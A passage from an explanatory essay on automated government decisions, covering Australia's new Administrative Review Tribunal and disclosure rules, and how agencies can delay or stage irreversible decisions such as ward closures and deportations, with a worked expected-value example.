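Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new Administrative Review Tribunal has to publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for policy, so a department can no longer count on a ruling like Carney's remaining unpublished. The Attorney-General's Department reports that the head of Social Services now receives a monthly account of tribunal and court cases. From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies will also have to state in their privacy policies when they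 use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people.

The Royal Commission also asked the government to "consider", but not necessarily adopt, two broader reforms. One was a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules that outside experts can examine. The other was a body to monitor and audit the systems. The audit body would do more than the framework to protect people who never appeal, because it could look for errors without waiting for a complaint.

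Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act lets people contest a solely automated decision but does not require the agency to look for others with the same problem.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

Decisions about money can look reversible when their effects are not. A government can refund a debt, but it cannot undo the years a family spent in poverty or apart. Other decisions are clearly irreversible. A successful appeal cannot help a woman who has been killed in the country an immigration agency deported her to.

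A government can delay a decision if new information is likely to arrive. Suppose a region is considering permanently closing a maternity ward because an AI system forecasts fewer births. There is a 30% chance that the forecast is wrong, and closing the ward would then do harm that the region values at 20 million. Keeping the ward open for another year costs 2 million and gives the region a 50% chance of discovering the error if there is one. Waiting therefore avoids an expected loss of 0.30 × 0.50 × 20 million = 3 million, which is more than it costs. If the extra year had only a 20% chance of revealing the error, the benefit would fall to 1.2 million and the region should decide now.

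Governments could also split a decision so that the irreversible part comes last. The region could move planned births to another hospital but keep the ward's building and equipment. The immigration agency could issue a provisional refusal, let the woman appeal, and deport her only if she loses. A right to appeal from abroad might be of no use to her.

An agency has a good reason to leave AI out of a decision that is too urgent to postpone, impossible to divide and unlike anything the system has been tested on. Officials may still make the wrong choice, perhaps more often than the AI would, but nobody has evidence that the AI would do better, and officials could mistake its guess for knowledge. A minister in that position could still use AI for the parts of the decision where it has a track record, such as forecasting how many hospital beds will be free next week.
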